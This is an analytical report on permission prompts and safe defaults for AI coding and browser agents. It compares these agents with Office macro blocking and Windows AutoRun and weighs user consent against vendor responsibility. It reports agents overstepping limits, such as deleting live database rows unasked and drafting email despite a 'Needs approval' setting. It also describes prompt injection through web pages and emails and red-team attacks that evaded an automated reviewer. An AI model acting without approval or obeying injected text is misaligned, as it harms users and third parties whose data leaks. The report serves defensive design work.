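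Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in only 21 of the reports, while in 130 the model had simply done something the user didn't intend. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of cases involved permanent loss. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but in 8 percent of cases they never did. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved the theft of passwords or other credentials. Users therefore learn a lot from experience about an agent's mistakes but very little about attacks. Someone may have good reason to trust an agent not to delete the wrong file without knowing whether it would resist a malicious web page.

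### Three readings of a 97 percent approval rate

Users may approve 97 percent of prompts because they are tired of them, because they correctly judge that most requests are harmless, or because they have come to trust the agent. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose two users each get 1,000 prompts, one of which is harmful, and each refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97 percent. The attentive user refuses the harmful request and 29 that wouldn't have done what they wanted, while the inattentive user refuses 30 at random and has only a 3 percent chance of catching the harmful one.

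A user who refused only harmful requests would approve 99.9 percent in this example. We would therefore expect a high approval rate from users with good judgement as well as from careless ones, and many real refusals probably have nothing to do with safety.

Users reject 39 percent of plans, which describe in ordinary language what the agent will do. That is 13 times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts. The rejections are evidence that users haven't stopped paying attention altogether, since someone too tired to make any decision would approve both. But people often have preferences about a plan even when it is safe, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user noticed a danger.

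For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern how to do the work. Many users may have no opinion on which command the agent should use, and may lack the knowledge to form one.

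Good judgement can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. Users had chosen which mode to use, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes. But manual approval did sometimes let serious harm through, either because a user approved the action or because a standing rule had already allowed it.

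Trust would explain why experienced users turn prompts off, and it might partly explain why refusals fell from 7 percent to 3 percent during 2026. But the agent may also have made fewer bad requests as the models improved, in which case users were right to refuse less. Anthropic doesn't describe how it calculated either approval rate, so a change of method could also explain some of the drop.

These explanations predict different results in tests that a vendor could run:

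| Test | Fatigue or habituation | Correct judgement | Growing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a harmful request | Users miss more as prompts pile up | Users catch most of them | Experienced users miss more, even early in a session |
| Redesign the prompt | Refusals of harmful requests rise for a while | Little change | Little change |
| Check records after the agent makes a visible mistake | Little lasting change | More refusals of similar requests | More refusals of every kind, and fewer sessions with prompts off |
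| Time decisions on unusual requests | Nearly as quick as on routine ones | Slower than on routine ones | Quicker as users gain experience |

Anthropic has run only the first of these tests, in its experiment with paid testers. Habituation could explain why the testers' catch rate fell, but not why it started low, which trust or lack of knowledge might explain. The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Users approve most requests because most are harmless, which teaches them to stop reading the requests, and some eventually decide they trust the agent enough to do without the prompts.

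### From programmers to shoppers and email users

People who use coding agents are still a small and unusual group. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. But fewer than 1 percent of people who used ChatGPT or Codex on a personal account had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent of those on organisational accounts.

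The people who use coding agents and the people who use agentic browsers overlap more than the contrast between programmers and shoppers suggests. People who aren't developers are taking up Codex faster than developers are. Claude Code is also no longer used only for programming, and data analysis and writing grew from about 10 percent of its sessions in October 2025 to about 20 percent in April 2026. The first users of agentic browsers, meanwhile, included many people who work in technology.

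Coding agents and browser agents differ more in their permission prompts than in their users. A coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, often in code that is hard to read. A browser agent that asked only before it sent or bought something would ask much less often, and most people can understand "send this email to your landlord". Users should therefore become habituated to its prompts more slowly. Johnston and colleagues also found that more than 10 percent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which must leave little attention for each agent. Someone booking a restaurant is less likely to run several at once.

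Careless approval can also do more lasting harm in a browser than in programming. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, and 31 percent of the file-damage cases with a known outcome were easy to reverse, but a user cannot take back a bank statement once a stranger has it.

The Claude Code record is therefore good evidence that many people will remove frequent prompts if the product lets them, but much weaker evidence of how often a shopper would approve a fraudulent purchase. Estimating that would require browser vendors to publish approval rates for each kind of action and the share of actions that never produced a prompt. That share may be very large in some products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that Comet, once started, ran without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent had for sensitive operations.

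## What happened when software makers changed the default

Until 2022, a Word or Excel file sent by email could infect a Windows computer after a single click. Office files can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks such as updating a spreadsheet, and criminals had used them to spread malware since the 1990s. When someone opened a file from the internet that contained macros, Office showed a security warning with a button marked "Enable content". Attackers wrote messages claiming that the document was important and the reader had to press the button to see it.

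Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would stop letting users enable macros from the internet with one click. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office now blocks these macros and displays a banner with a "Learn More" button but no button to enable them. To run them anyway, the user has to find the file in Windows, open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". Macros still run if the file is in a trusted folder or if a trusted publisher has digitally signed them.

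Ducklin explains in *Office macro security* that a setting to block risky macros existed before 2022, but it was off by default, and turning it on took an administrator or some confidence in editing Windows' internal settings. After the default changed, people had to make an effort to run a risky macro rather than to avoid one.

### The fall in macro attacks

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* and an IBM review of 2023 report large falls in macro attacks, as measured by the two security companies, which monitor malicious email. In the table, container files are archives and disk images that hold other files, and shortcut files are Windows links that can start a program.

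| What the company measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint: use of attachments with macros | October 2021 to June 2022 | Down about 66% |
| Proofpoint: campaigns using container or shortcut files | October 2021 to June 2022 | Up nearly 175% |
| IBM: spam emails carrying documents with macros | 2022 to 2023 | Down 93% |

The first fall came too early for the block itself to explain most of it. Preview users began getting the change in April 2022, but the general release started on July 27, after the period Proofpoint measured, and some business versions didn't get it until January 2023. Attackers probably abandoned macros because they knew the block was coming, which is also Proofpoint's explanation.

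The early numbers were small enough for a few gangs to affect them. Computer Weekly reports that Proofpoint saw just under 70 campaigns with the main type of macro in October 2021 and about 21 in June 2022. An older type of Excel macro became more common again in March 2022, probably because a single group sent more email.

The later figures are more convincing. By early 2023 macros had almost disappeared from Proofpoint's data, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros*, and IBM saw close to none after late March. A determined user could still unblock a macro, but apparently too few did to be worth an attacker's time. The default therefore gave some protection even to people who would have overridden it.

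A second click in Chrome's malware warnings did little to stop people, but the extra steps in Office are a much bigger obstacle. The Office user has to leave the document and know where to look, rather than just click another button on the same screen.

### What attackers did instead

These figures count attacks rather than victims, so they can't show whether fewer people ended up with malware. In June, NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity agency, was already warning that criminals had changed their methods in response to Microsoft's plans.

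Attackers first got around the block by putting documents inside disk images. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet, and Office uses it to decide which macros to block. The disk image got the label, but the document inside it didn't. Microsoft partly closed this gap in November 2022, and major criminal groups then used disk images much less. In early 2023 several groups turned to attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. They did this for about three months, and IBM thinks they stopped because Microsoft began blocking dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents.

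Attackers then moved towards links and PDF files, which are harder to block because so many legitimate emails contain them. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in one month. The macro block had taken away an easy and dependable method, but the more capable gangs had the resources to keep looking for others.

Some attackers now use a technique called ClickFix, in which a fake error message or job application persuades the user to copy a command and paste it into Windows. Microsoft (2025) reported that attackers used ClickFix to gain initial access in 47 percent of the attacks its Defender Experts team had notified customers about over the previous year. Like attacks that relied on the "Enable content" button, ClickFix exploits users' willingness to follow instructions, but it has no button for Microsoft to remove. ClickFix began more than two years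 after the macro block, and Microsoft doesn't attribute its rise to the block.

### The temporary reversal

Microsoft briefly withdrew the macro block before its general release. According to The Hacker News (2022), an employee wrote on July 6, 2022, that "a rollback has started" because of feedback, and apologised that it had begun before Microsoft announced it. Microsoft said the rollback was temporary, and on July 20 it announced that the rollout would resume.

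Ducklin attributes the complaints to organisations whose everyday macros had stopped working because they shared documents through cloud services, including Microsoft's own, and hadn't marked those servers as trusted. When Microsoft resumed the rollout, the changes it described were clearer instructions for users and administrators, including what to do about files on shared servers. It had apparently underestimated how many people depended on the old behaviour and how much help they would need to make exceptions.

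A browser vendor that restricts its agent should expect stronger objections than Microsoft faced when it blocked macros from the internet in Office. Most Office users never need those macros, so the block doesn't affect them, but many people install an agentic browser so that it can act in their accounts.

### How far the macro case applies to prompt injection

Malicious macros and prompt injections both place a stranger's instructions in something the user wants to read, and the software can carry them out with the user's own access. Approval prompts offer similarly limited protection against both, since the user usually wants to get on with the task and can't see what is wrong.

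A browser can't block prompt injections the way Office blocks macros. A macro is a separate part of a file, so Office can find it, switch it off and still display the document. A prompt injection consists of ordinary words on a page that the agent has to read to do its task, such as booking a restaurant. The browser could label everything from the web as untrusted, but the label wouldn't distinguish the attack from the opening hours and booking form the agent needs.

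Labels based on where content came from can also get lost, as happened with the disk images. A stranger's instructions may reach the agent through a calendar entry or a document saved on the user's computer, and the agent could mistake either for the user's own material.

A vendor can more easily set a default for what the agent may reach or do. For example, it could keep the agent out of email until the user grants access, or prevent it from sending money. Like the macro block, such a limit would hold even if the model treated everything an attacker wrote as true. It would also stop the agent from doing some jobs people want it for, so the vendor would have to decide which ones justify the risk.

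### Windows AutoRun

Microsoft's change to AutoRun is better evidence that changing a default can reduce infections, because the company counted infected computers rather than attacks. AutoRun could start a program, or offer to start one, when someone inserted a disc or USB drive. Malware such as the Conficker worm used it to spread through USB drives.

Windows 7 no longer ran programs from USB drives automatically, and Microsoft made the same change available for the older XP and Vista in 2009. But users had to look for it themselves until February 2011, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011). Microsoft then offered it as an optional update and later installed it automatically.

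By May 2011, Microsoft's removal tool was finding 59 percent fewer Autorun infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74 percent fewer on Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reports that infections changed little on Windows 7, which already had the safer setting, and on an older version of XP that no longer received updates. If this malware had been dying out on its own, infections should have fallen on those systems too.

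The comparison is imperfect because people who keep using an unsupported version of Windows may differ from other users in many ways. But the fall on XP and Vista came when Microsoft started delivering the fix, about two years after careful users could first have installed it. The side effects seem to have been small. People could no longer start a program from the window that appeared when they plugged in a USB drive. Malware could still spread in other ways, such as by tricking people into installing it.

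### Fewer notification requests, and one new warning

Permission prompts can themselves be a nuisance. Websites used to be able to ask for permission to send notifications as soon as a page opened. According to Mozilla, Firefox users saw 1.45 billion of these requests in one month and accepted 23.66 million, or 1.6 percent. They clicked "Not Now" about 500 million times, which would take nearly 139,000 hours at one second per click.

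Since version 72, Firefox has let a site open the notification permission prompt only after the user has clicked, tapped or pressed a key. Otherwise, it shows a small icon in the address bar. In a test version with this rule, users allowed 52 percent of first-time requests. The higher rate doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, because the rule mostly removed requests that people didn't want, and people who have already interacted with a site are probably more interested in its notifications.

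Chrome also asked users for a permission they usually did not grant. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *Shhh...be Quiet!*, found that notifications accounted for 74 percent of all its permission prompts, yet users granted only 10 percent of these on desktop computers and 21 percent on Android. Google introduced a less intrusive prompt for sites whose requests people rarely granted, and for users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Interrupt Me*, found that the average refusal rate fell by 30 percent and the average grant rate by only 5 percent.

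This approach is less suitable for an agent's confirmation prompts. If almost everyone refuses a request, a browser can safely refuse it for them, and the worst result is a missed notification. Users approve almost all of an agent's requests, but a browser that approved them automatically would also approve the rare attack unless it had some other way to recognise it.

In October 2026 Google did the opposite by adding a prompt. Chrome now asks for permission before opening a public website without HTTPS, the encryption that stops others on the network from reading or altering a page. Previously, Chrome labelled such pages "Not Secure" only after opening them, when an attacker could already have interfered. Users had been able to turn on the prompt since 2022. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on October 21 that it was on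 by default for everyone.

Google waited until the warning would be rare. The share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Google also exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, and tested the change on a small share of users. Before the launch, it asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic to fix their sites.

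Early figures quoted in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggest the preparation worked. Nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent see three or more. By comparison, the user in the earlier example sees 200 confirmation prompts a week. Once a user approves a site, Chrome repeats the warning only if they don't visit the site for at least two weeks. These figures show that the warning is rarely a nuisance, but Google hasn't yet reported how many people obey it or whether it has prevented attacks.

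### Experiments with preselected choices

None of these companies randomly assigned the new default when it launched, but websites can easily randomize the defaults in cookie banners. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Preselecting options had a large effect on what people agreed to. The researchers estimated that if visitors had to opt in to each purpose, fewer than 0.1 percent would consent to third-party tracking. Visitors could ignore the banner, so a low rate of consent doesn't mean that everyone else considered and rejected tracking.

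Defaults also have large effects in other areas. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 35 percent of people choosing an option when they have to select it and 65 percent when it is preselected. The results varied a lot, and two studies found the opposite effect. Defaults had a larger effect when people took them as a recommendation. If an agent has access to email by default, users might take that as a sign that the vendor considers it safe.

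The true average may be smaller, because experiments that find an effect are more likely to get published. Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters for nudges, a broader group of methods that includes defaults, reminders and other changes to how people see a choice. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and got 0.04, but noted that some nudges could still work.

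An average across so many methods is a poor guide to defaults alone, and publication bias can't easily explain why AutoRun infections fell on some versions of Windows but not on others. But companies also choose what to publish. Microsoft had good reason to announce a 74 percent fall in infections, and a vendor whose new default had no effect would probably not publicize the result.

### Automated review in Claude Code

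Anthropic's change to Claude Code is the case most like an agentic browser. Unlike Microsoft's macro block, which took an ability away, it lets the agent do more without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the old rule of asking before every file change and command "a safe default" but said it prevented people from leaving the agent to work on a large task.

Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have used the automated reviewer by default. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Claude Code also ignores the broadest standing rules while the reviewer is on, so a user who once allowed every Python program gets more protection than before. People who had already chosen another default could keep it, though some got a prompt suggesting they switch.

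According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions. That is the purpose of the change, but it also gives the agent more time to go wrong before anyone looks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with attacks designed to get past it, and it missed 12 percent of them. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, it missed 7 percent, although Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the improvements.

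On October 22, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. It said its tests had helped strengthen the reviewer across its products, but it published results only for Claude Code.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions of real work from May and June 2026, when users still had to turn on automated review. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions with automated review and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. The sessions came only from accounts that allowed their data to be used this way.

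Anthropic didn't randomly assign these sessions to a mode, so the two groups may have involved different work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he usually relies on the reviewer but checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems, where the worst accidents can happen. If many people do the same, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious harm even if both methods are equally safe.

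Suppose that, in both modes, serious harm occurs in 10 percent of flagged sessions that involve live systems and 1 percent of those that don't. If 59 percent of flagged manual sessions and 16 percent of flagged automated ones involved live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, as Anthropic found. The share involving live systems would have to differ greatly between the two modes to explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

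The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. If the systems flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 260 of every 1,000 automated ones, there would be about six seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 in each mode. Anthropic hasn't published the actual flagging rates. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, since people may leave the agent running longer with automated review, giving it more chances to do harm.

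Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids these problems because the reviewer and the testers judged the same commands. The reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous ones, and the testers blocked 13.6 percent. But the experiment measured refusals rather than harm in real projects. Anthropic could have measured the effect on real projects by giving the new default to a random half of its users a few weeks before the other half, then comparing all the sessions in each half, including those in which people switched back to manual approval. Leaving those out would bring back the same bias, since people may switch back for their riskiest work.

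## What current browsers leave to the user, and whether consent can carry the risk

Less than a year after launching Atlas, OpenAI scheduled it to stop working on August 9, 2026. Its agent features moved into ChatGPT and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. A former Atlas user can now choose among three browsers, and the choice affects which accounts an attacker could reach through the agent.

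The first, described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, runs on a remote computer and starts signed out of the user's accounts. When a task needs an account, the user signs in through a form that hides the password from the model. The account stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. The second is built into the ChatGPT desktop app and also keeps its own sign-ins, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The third is an extension that works in the user's everyday copy of Chrome, where they may already be signed in to their email and bank. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends it only for tasks that need those accounts.

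### What each agent can reach

Most competitors also work in the user's everyday browser. Claude in Chrome uses the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and Gemini can open every site the user can, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Microsoft doesn't let Copilot in Edge use saved passwords but does let it use cookies, which are enough to open any account where the user is still signed in.

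Sources disagree on whether Comet asks for approval before acting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* says it runs without approval steps, but ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports an update that made it ask before logging in or buying something. The Index's researchers relied on public information and didn't test how agents behaved, so they may have missed the update. Users can also change the assistant's permissions from the homepage, according to Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands*.

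| Product | Accounts the agent can use | What happens by default | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Only those the user opens there | Asks before each new site, and before payments and bookings | Let ChatGPT judge sites itself, or allow all of them |
| Codex Chrome extension | Those open in Chrome | Asks before each new site | Allow all sites, a setting marked "Elevated Risk" |
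| Claude in Chrome, newer side panel | Those open in Chrome | An automated reviewer checks each action and sometimes asks the user | Approve each action, or turn off approvals and automatic checks |
| Gemini in Chrome | Those open in Chrome | User approves a plan, then confirms sensitive steps | Turn the agent off |
| Copilot in Edge | Those open in Edge | Asks for attention when buying, booking or sending email | Name sites it must never visit |
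| Comet | Those open in Comet | Asks before logging in or buying | Switch the assistant's permissions |

Most of these agents are for paying customers and act only after the user gives them a task. *Microsoft Edge feels more like Copilot than a browser now* (Windows Latest, 2026) reports that Copilot filled Edge's new tab page by default in March 2026. But Edge users still need a subscription, and have to accept a notice about the risks, before Copilot will click and type for them.

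Brave and Firefox have been more cautious. Brave began testing an agent in a preview version in December 2025. Users had to turn it on, and it ran in a separate profile without their existing sign-ins. In February 2026 Mozilla gave Firefox a single switch that blocks its AI features. The AI Mode that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested in Firefox had too little access to do much in users' accounts.

Vendors block fewer sites than a cautious user might expect. Anthropic blocks adult and pirated content and asks before opening financial sites, according to its *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Microsoft blocks adult and gambling sites, and asks the user to watch or take over on higher-risk sites such as banking and email. Neither company blocks email altogether, although any stranger can put text in front of the agent by emailing the user.

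Google relies more on limits that the user never sees. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written by a member of Chrome's security team, describes two. A separate model checks whether each action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker can't easily give it instructions directly. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and a shorter one of sites where it may click and type, but Google started with a single list for both.

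### Settings that don't do what users expect

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the permission settings of five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser that had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking permission, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so elsewhere. OpenAI's current cloud browser is a clear improvement because it asks about each new site.

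Other settings gave users less control than they appeared to. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The only other choices were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require Claude to ask every time. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the two researchers found no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. They explored the app by hand and may have missed a setting, but customers could miss it too.

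They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. Researchers wanted systems that demanded little of users, had precisely defined rules, and enforced those rules without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and the commercial agents did better on this.

A user who wants more control over Claude in Chrome can switch from automatic to manual approval, but this may not make them safer. Anthropic describes its check of each action as part of automatic mode and leaves it unclear whether the check also runs in manual mode. If it doesn't, the user loses an automated reviewer, and in Anthropic's coding test people did far worse than an automated reviewer.

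Wang, Li and Tian (2026) defend a role for people in agent security in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They examined 21 agents on the market as of April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval while running, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. None used a model to check every action against the user's original request. Wang and colleagues treat this as large-scale evidence that human participation is more reliable.

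That conclusion doesn't follow from the counts. A vendor might add approval prompts because they are easy to build, or because they make the user look responsible for what happens next. The count of zero is also hard to reconcile with Google's description, four months earlier, of a model that does this job in Chrome, though Chrome may not have been among the 21 products.

### Whether users really consent

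Consent can justify leaving a risk with users only if the vendor has disclosed the risk and users understand it, have a real alternative, are agreeing to something specific, and can change their minds.

Vendors do best on disclosure, describing the dangers of their own products more plainly than most companies do. Google warns that a malicious instruction could make Gemini send the user's emails to an outside service without the user knowing. Microsoft gives the example of a recipe page that diverts Copilot from buying ingredients to collecting sensitive information.

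Vendors are much less open about the odds of a successful attack. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for browser agents in 24 of the 40 safety fields it examined. Anthropic is an exception, but its figures are hard for customers to use. Its safety guide gives an attack success rate below 0.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Its general release announcement, which draws on a harder test, reports no successful attacks on Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 with all safeguards on, and a rate of 0.3 percent for Fable 5. Customers would also need to know how often agents encounter attacks, which vendors are best placed to estimate. OpenAI monitors for attacks on its users, and Anthropic collects attacks through what it calls real-world monitoring.

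Understanding is a harder condition to meet, even for someone who reads everything. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions Claude can't take whatever the user permits, but the safety guide makes the user responsible for Claude's purchases. The permissions guide also prohibits Claude from following instructions in emails or web content. A successful prompt injection makes Claude do exactly that, so the rule states a goal that Anthropic can't guarantee. Google uses more careful wording, such as "aims to ask".

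Most people won't study these documents, judging by how few Android users understood app permissions and how many people in Svirsky's experiment avoided finding out what they were giving up. A vendor could check understanding directly by asking the user, before giving the agent access to an inbox, what a stranger's email might make the agent do. A user who can't answer hasn't meaningfully accepted that risk, even if they clicked to agree.

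People at home can do the task themselves. But a choice between an agent with access to everything and no agent at all is a poor one, and the safer options in between take effort. To keep Copilot out of signed-in accounts, Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies or starting with a new browser profile. If this took the invented user 15 minutes, or $5 worth of time, and halved their expected loss of $21 a year, it would pay for itself within six months. Still, few people are likely to do it, judging by how long Windows users went without the AutoRun fix while they had to find it themselves. OpenAI's cloud browser provides this separation by default.

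The condition that consent be specific is harder to meet with agents than with most software. OpenAI's extension asks permission for each website by host name, such as example.com. Permission to use an email site covers every message that anyone has sent to that inbox, so a user who approves the site can't know whose words the agent will read there.

Vendors also change what an agent can do after people have started using it. At launch, Atlas's agent couldn't download files, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, but the built-in browser that replaced Atlas can. Anthropic's test version of Claude for Chrome blocked financial services, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, while the current version asks for permission. Anthropic has also tightened a rule, and Claude can no longer make purchases that users of the test version could approve. Each change may be sensible,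 but users' consent to the earlier product doesn't cover the later one.

The last condition, being able to withdraw consent, is partly met. Google has an off switch, and Anthropic's extension lists every site the user has approved and lets them revoke each one. Giving permission is still easier than withdrawing it. In Claude in Chrome, it takes one click on "Always allow actions on this site", while revoking it requires opening a menu, going to the extension's settings, and finding the site in a list. Withdrawal also affects only future actions, so it can't retrieve a letter that an attacker has already copied.

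### People who never agreed

An inbox contains other people's information, such as a sister's medical news, a client's contract, or a friend's new address. Its owner can accept a risk to their own money, but not on behalf of everyone who has written to them.

Someone who has never used an agent could face a greater risk than the people who do. Suppose this person has emailed 200 people, 20 of whom use agentic browsers. In the earlier example, each user has about a 1 percent chance of being hijacked in a year. If one hijacking in ten exposes the inbox, there is about a 2 percent chance each year that at least one of those 20 inboxes leaks, which is twice any one user's chance of being hijacked. The non-user saves no time in return and probably doesn't know which of their friends use an agent.

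Anthropic advises users not to let Claude interact with sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out almost every inbox, calendar and social network. Yet when Anthropic announced the general release, its example of a task was drafting email replies. It also recommends the product for internal dashboards, although it warns in its safety guide against using Claude in work accounts with sensitive company data. Users are unlikely to follow advice that would keep them from using the product for the tasks it is promoted for.

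Senders can't protect themselves either. They could ask each recipient to keep agents away from their messages, but nobody does this before sending an email, and a recipient who agreed might forget. Only the user or the vendor can reduce this risk, and the user has little reason to think about it.

### The case for letting users decide

People need very different things from an agent. For someone who can't use a mouse or finds long forms exhausting, an agent that works in their accounts may let them manage their own affairs instead of handing them to a relative. For someone else, it saves five minutes. A vendor that sets one level of access for everyone will get it wrong for at least one of these people.

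Michael and Roesner give a smaller, hypothetical example of a vendor that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate a customer who wants to use a specialist travel agent, and it would still be too permissive for one who never wants the details shared. Wang and colleagues add that even a perfect model couldn't settle every such case, because only the user has the missing information. They also point out that a direct rule, such as limiting the agent to a single folder, leaves less room for error than a model's guess about what the user meant.

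Blocking also deprives users of time savings. In the earlier example, the agent saves each user $1,733 worth of time a year against an expected loss of $21, a better trade than adults accept when they drive to a restaurant instead of eating at home. If a vendor closed all signed-in accounts to the agent and this halved the time it saved, each user would lose about $867 worth of time a year to avoid an expected loss of at most $21. Across 10 million users, that is about $8.7 billion in lost time to prevent at most $208 million in losses.

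These figures depend on the low risk assumed in the example. If the risk were a hundred times higher, closing the accounts would be worthwhile. The user may have the same right to decide in both cases, but whether the decision is good depends on the risk, and the user can't tell which case they are in.

The argument for choice convincingly supports keeping options available. It doesn't establish which option a vendor should preselect, though some option has to be the default. It also doesn't help the sister with the medical news.

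### The case for holding the vendor responsible

Current terms put most of the burden on the user. Google tells people in its guide, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task," including unexpected purchases. Anthropic has a similar rule. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it told users to "weigh the tradeoffs" and limit their exposure, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI launches its new agentic AI Atlas browser*.

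The software developer Simon Willison objected to this in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), writing that delegating such decisions was "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". He also tried Watch Mode, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away, but it didn't start on GitHub or on a bank's website. A user who relied on the description of Watch Mode would have been mistaken about their protection there, through no fault of their own.

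A vendor can learn things that a single user can't, because the user sees only one inbox, usually with nothing wrong in it. The vendor can see an attack spreading across many accounts, measure which defences work, and send everyone a fix overnight. Parker describes Google doing much of this for Chrome, with automated attacks that test each change to the product.

The vendor also sees the total harm. In the example, a defence that halved hijackings would save 10 million users $104 million a year, but each user would save only about $10, too little for most people to spend an evening on. A vendor that had to pay for hijackings would spend $50 million on that defence. A vendor whose terms leave the losses with users has less reason to, though it still has a reputation to protect.

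Making the vendor pay for every loss would also cause problems. The vendor might remove useful features or charge more for them, and users who expected compensation might take less care. A vendor also cannot know that a customer who typed Sunday meant to book for Saturday.

A fairer division of responsibility would depend on whose instruction the agent followed. If a user tells the agent to buy a flight and regrets it, that was the user's decision. If the agent obeys hidden text in a hotel review, the user made no such decision, and the vendor chose the design that let the text through. Google's rule treats both cases alike. Cases in between, such as when a user has turned off every check, would be difficult, but courts and insurers routinely deal with shared fault.

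### Safe defaults with limited exceptions

The two positions conflict less if the vendor chooses a safe default and the user can make deliberate exceptions to it. The agent could start without access to any account. For the restaurant booking, the user would give it access to the calendar but not to email, and that access would end when the task did.

Parts of this design already exist. OpenAI's cloud browser starts signed out of all accounts, but each sign-in lasts beyond the task that needed it, so the agent could have access to ten accounts a few months later. OpenAI's Chrome extension is stricter about browsing history. Codex must ask each time it needs the history, its access covers only that request, and there is no "always allow" option. The same rule would suit an inbox, which usually contains more secrets than a browsing history.

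Anthropic sets stricter defaults for organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Claude in Chrome is off by default for them, and even after an administrator turns it on, it can't open any website until the administrator allows particular sites or changes the rule. A person at home may have the same kind of medical letters in their email, but Claude in Chrome starts with much wider access for them. Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant Permissions* also describes controls that let a company's administrators require case-by-case approval. Such limits are already technically possible, so the main obstacle to using them at home is probably convenience.

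Exceptions have to be rare enough for people to think about each one. If the invented user's 20 weekly tasks lead to five requests for access, the user faces five decisions instead of 200. But fewer requests may not be enough, since people in Yan's experiment who had told the assistant to ask first usually agreed when it did. It would therefore be safer to let some requests expire unanswered and to put the most dangerous settings outside the prompt, as Microsoft did with Office macros.

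Some limits could apply regardless of what the user approves. For example, a browser could prevent an agent that has read a stranger's email from sending anything to a new address during the same task. Ordinary code could enforce this rule. The rule would sometimes block a legitimate request, such as forwarding an invoice to a new accountant, and the user would have to send that email by hand.

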